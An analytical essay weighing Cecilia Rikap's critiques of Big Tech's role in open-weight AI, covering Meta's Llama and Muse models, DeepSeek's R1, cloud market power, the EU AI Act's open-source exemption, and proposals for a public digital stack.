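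In the OpenInfra Foundation's *Stewardship, Not Ownership*, Collier writes that the foundation works "without privileging any single contributor, vendor, or use case". Even if it does, large companies can still steer PyTorch together. Four of the five Big Tech firms have had seats on the board from the start, and so has Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that PyTorch runs on.

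## Llama, DeepSeek and the debate over open-weight models

Llama is a family of language models that Meta began releasing in 2023. Meta intended the first version for researchers, but somebody leaked the weights, and Meta then offered Llama 2 to businesses as well. In the Common Wealth report, Rikap writes that this accident quickly became Meta's business model. She thought Llama might do for Meta what Android had done for Google.

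### What Meta gains from Llama

Rikap takes most of Meta's motives from Zuckerberg's explanations. Some are the usual benefits of a free release, such as early feedback from outsiders and happier employees, which Rikap connects to Meta's mass layoffs in 2023. Unlike OpenAI, Meta didn't sell access to its language models, so a free release put little of its income at risk and could draw users away from ChatGPT. If Llama became the standard, Meta could also more easily combine other people's innovations with its own.

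Rikap argues that Zuckerberg left out the cost of running the model. Meta had no public cloud, so businesses that wanted to use Llama usually rented computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. These companies therefore collected an indirect fee even though the weights were free. She concludes that Meta depends on them "to make Llama work", which goes a bit too far, because Meta has its own data centres and mostly Llama's users needed those of other companies.

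She also mentions a "hidden clause" requiring companies with more than 700 million active users to get a separate licence from Meta. But Meta published the clause openly in the Llama 2 licence in July 2023, under the heading "Additional Commercial Terms".

Rikap thinks Meta wanted to stop others from building too big a business on Llama without paying. But the limit of 700 million users applied to a company's users in the month before Llama 2 came out, so a start-up that reached that number later could keep using that version. The clause mainly affected firms that were already giants, such as Google and Apple. It also set no fee and left Meta to decide whether to give permission. Each new version of Llama set a new date for counting users, though, so a fast-growing company might have needed Meta's permission for the next one.

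Another licence term would have supported Rikap's argument better. Until Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, the licence prohibited developers from using Llama's output to improve any language model outside the Llama family, even though Meta could learn from their work on Llama.

### From Llama to Muse

Llama never became the Android of language models. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Chinese companies took the lead in open-weight models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that without two American releases that October, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. One possible reason Llama lost its early lead is that developers can often switch a program from one language model to another with small changes, while moving from TensorFlow to PyTorch means rewriting a lot of code.

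Meta's newer models belong to a family called Muse. Meta announced the first in *Introducing Muse Spark* on 8 April 2026 and did not release its weights. In July, it announced an upgrade in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* and launched a model API, a service that lets developers use a model on Meta's computers, presumably for a fee.

Meta still releases open models. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a home computer with one good graphics card. Davison (2026) reports in *Meta launches open AI model* that it has an Apache licence, so there is no limit on users. On 15 October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Lambert thinks the two American releases that month roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese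 open models.

Rikap's theory fits this history fairly well. In 2024 she argued that Meta was open partly because it didn't sell access to its models. Once Meta had a model worth selling, it kept the weights private, as she would expect. Muse Spark Open is harder to explain, because Meta gave away something it could presumably have charged for. But Meta had already released Muse Spark 1.3 by then, and in September it would not say whether it planned to open that model.

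### How DeepSeek made R1

In January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in the United States, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a single day.

Rikap (2025) responded within weeks in the Latin American magazine *Nueva Sociedad*. In the French version, *L'irruption de DeepSeek, ou la nécessité de repenser la souveraineté numérique*, she attributes R1's low cost to distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. She also writes that the last phase of training cost only $5.6 million, although DeepSeek kept the total cost secret.

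The $5.6 million figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers the whole official training run of V3, an earlier model, at an assumed price of $2 per hour for each chip. It leaves out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek then made R1 from V3's base model for another $294,000, according to a later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which Rikap couldn't have seen. So she mistook the cost of the first and most expensive stage for the cost of the last, though she was right that the total is unknown.

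R1's reasoning ability also comes mainly from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first applied this to V3's base model to make R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor. The model generated 16 answers to each question, and a program checked whether the final results were correct. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek used some of R1-Zero's reasoning to prepare R1, then trained R1 in further rounds.

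The papers describe distillation from DeepSeek's own models. DeepSeek used about 800,000 worked examples to train six smaller models, four based on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Llama. It also distilled R1's reasoning into the finished version of V3.

Rikap presents it as an established fact that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, but this was an accusation made by OpenAI. DeepSeek's papers don't rule it out. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages it collected for V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It denies adding such material on purpose in the last part of V3's initial training, though it has an obvious interest in denying this.

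In her conclusion, Rikap recommends that governments use distillation to build their own AI cheaply. But distillation only works if somebody else has already trained a strong model, so a government that relied on it would still depend on the companies she wants it to escape.

### Nvidia and the cloud giants

Rikap argues that cheap models endanger Nvidia because developers may no longer need huge numbers of its newest chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are safer, in her view, because they earn mainly from their clouds rather than from selling models. If cheap models lead more people to use AI, they will rent out more computing power, no matter who made the models.

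Her prediction about Nvidia looks wrong so far. In October 2025, Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. She could have anticipated its growth from her reasoning about cloud providers, since more use of AI also increases demand for the chips that run it.

The prediction about the cloud giants has been more accurate. Microsoft and Amazon both added R1 to their clouds within two weeks of its release. Rikap had expected distrust of China to put companies and governments off DeepSeek, but a customer who runs R1 on Amazon's computers sends no data to DeepSeek. The open weights let American cloud companies earn money from a Chinese model that some of their customers would otherwise have avoided.

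In a later policy paper, *A Progressive Roadmap for Expanding European Digital Sovereignty*, Rikap (2025) goes further and claims that even DeepSeek and Meta, which have their own processors, depend on Big Tech's clouds to sell their models as a service. This claim is too strong, because DeepSeek sells access to its models directly and Meta now has its own API. The big clouds bring them extra customers, partly because many companies already keep their data there.

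Users of open models can also run them elsewhere. The investor Alfred Chuang, writing in Fortune (2025), names Together and Fireworks, which run models for customers, and Lambda Labs and Fluidstack, which he says compete with the big three on price. Chuang's firm invests in this industry, so he has a reason to overstate how competitive it is.

Developers can also run the models on local computers. If a developer stores each parameter in four bits, a common way to shrink a model, Muse Glimmer takes up about 15 gigabytes and Muse Spark Open about 400. The smaller one fits on a good gaming PC. Meta advertises the larger one for Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio, an expensive desktop computer. A developer who buys one still pays a Big Tech company, but for a single purchase rather than as rent.

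Download counts can't show how much of the work that open models do takes place on the three big clouds, because a company may download a model once and run it many times on anyone's computers. Nagle and Yue came closer in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), using data from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many different models. Closed models handled about 80 per cent of the text, even though they cost six times as much on average. This suggests that most customers weren't looking for the cheapest alternative to Big Tech's products, but it doesn't show whose computers ran the open models.

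Even if most open models run on the big clouds, the cloud giants are in a weaker position with them than with closed models. Intellectual rent depends on controlling access to knowledge, but Amazon can't control access to R1. A customer who finds Amazon's price too high can run the same weights elsewhere. Amazon's income from R1 is therefore closer to an ordinary fee for using its machines, unless the customer also relies on Amazon's closed tools and would find it hard to leave.

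Alibaba fits Rikap's argument better than Meta does. It publishes the Qwen models and also runs the world's fourth-largest cloud, so it can give away the models and sell the cloud computing to run them.

### Where Rikap stands in the debate

Supporters think open weights spread power. A Linux Foundation article, *DeepSeek Proves It*, predicts that open-source innovation will win and benefit everyone, including Big Tech and Nvidia, though its author admits to being biased. In a more political version of the argument, Brookings (2025) says DeepSeek proves that start-ups drive innovation in AI and that governments should use antitrust law to promote competition.

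Safety critics worry about misuse of open-weight models because a company can switch off a closed model or block a user, but it can't take back weights that people have downloaded. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that for some very capable models the risks of open release may outweigh the benefits. DeepSeek acknowledges some of these risks in the R1 paper, warning that further training could weaken a public model's safety protections and that users can trick R1 into producing dangerous plans, such as instructions for making explosives.

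David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West hold the views closest to Rikap's. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), they accept that open models can offer some transparency and let others reuse and extend them. But they argue that openness does little to reduce concentration, because a few companies control the computing power, the data and the main development frameworks. They also accuse companies of using the language of openness to win favourable regulation.

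Rikap asks who controls AI and who profits from it. Her answer doesn't support a ban on open weights, which would leave users with closed models from much the same companies. It also doesn't justify exempting open models from regulation, since Meta can gain power from a free model too. She says little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a risk that a publicly owned model with open weights would pose as much as Meta's would.

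Rikap's disagreement with Brookings is easier to test. In the Roadmap, she lists AI models among the services that tend towards natural monopoly, where one provider is more efficient than several. The market for open-weight models in 2026 doesn't look like a natural monopoly. Lambert describes it as cut-throat, with several companies overtaking one another within months. Rikap's case for public control is stronger for the cloud, which the same three firms have dominated for years.

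### The exemption in the EU AI Act

In the Common Wealth report, Rikap criticises the EU AI Act for leaving open-source models outside its scrutiny. She says this favours Meta directly and the cloud giants that run Llama indirectly.

The exemption in Article 53 is narrower than she suggests. It frees the developer of a qualifying open model from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but Rikap wants companies to publish the data itself.

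The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest version of Llama 3.1, so the exemption doesn't cover it. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the exemption doesn't extend to the most advanced models. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also exclude licences that restrict use above a certain number of users. Llama would therefore lose the benefit that Rikap thought it would get, because of the clause she criticised.

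Some strong models may still qualify for the exemption. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. But the exemption also helps universities and other non-profit developers, and Rikap herself points out that large companies find it easier to comply with regulation. Abolishing the exemption could hurt the kind of project she wants to encourage.

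### A public alternative

Rikap sets out her own proposal most fully in *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (Rikap, Durand and colleagues, 2024). It calls for a "public-led digital stack", meaning publicly run data centres, AI models and other digital services that work together. International non-profit consortia would provide the computing power. Public institutions, with representatives of states and civil society, would govern AI models and search engines as common property. Companies could sell their own software in a public marketplace. Governments would buy from this marketplace and end their contracts with Big Tech as soon as the law allowed.

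In the Roadmap, Rikap also proposes a research agency inspired by CERN, the European physics laboratory, and suggests starting with one sector, such as health or education. Taxes on large technology companies would pay part of the cost. In her article on DeepSeek, she argues that public models would also be easier for citizens to audit. Stokel-Walker (2025), in *Will China’s DeepSeek liberate AI from US tech giants?*, also saw a chance for affordable public-sector AI, but warned of the political consequences of relying on a Chinese model.

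Training a public model is now within reach. In 2024 Rikap wrote that no existing institution could afford to build a large language model without technology controlled by Big Tech or Nvidia. Since then Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre have trained Apertus, an open model, on a public supercomputer, though still with Nvidia's chips. Singapore's government-backed SEA-LION project took a cheaper route and adapted Llama to South-East Asian languages. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, compares the computing time:

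| Model | Starting point | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Trained from scratch | 2.8 million |
| Apertus 70B | Trained from scratch | About 6 million |
| Llama-SEA-LION v3 70B | Meta's Llama | About 76,000 |

Adapting Llama took a little over 1 per cent of the computing time that Apertus needed, though the comparison is rough because the chips differ. Singapore gained a lot from Meta's release, which is hard to fit into Rikap's account. But Singapore also depended on Meta deciding to publish another good model.

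*Olmo 3* (2025) describes another open model, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which also published its training data. Training the largest version would have cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, again excluding earlier research. Neither Olmo 3 nor Apertus competes with the best models of late 2026, but a school or hospital may not need a model that capable.

The main difficulty is the rest of the stack. A public cloud would have to run models for millions of people and offer enough other services to replace Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's. Rikap admits the cost would be substantial, and she and her colleagues consider digital sovereignty out of reach for most states acting alone. In the Common Wealth report, she notes that the £300 million the British government had set aside for public AI computing was about half what Google spent on a single data centre in 2022. Europe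 also has little chance of catching up soon with Nvidia in chip design or with Taiwan's TSMC in chip manufacturing. She suggests that European governments buy chips together to get better terms.

By Rikap's own argument, Amazon can offer an open-source public model to customers and charge for the computing power, just as it does with Llama. She calls for rules against the private capture of open solutions but doesn't explain how they would work. A licence that barred Amazon from doing this would no longer be open source in the usual sense.

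The proposal therefore relies on governments to use the public cloud even if Amazon's is better or cheaper. Rikap wants them to buy all their digital services through it, which would guarantee demand. But hospitals and schools would have to put up with its shortcomings while it caught up.
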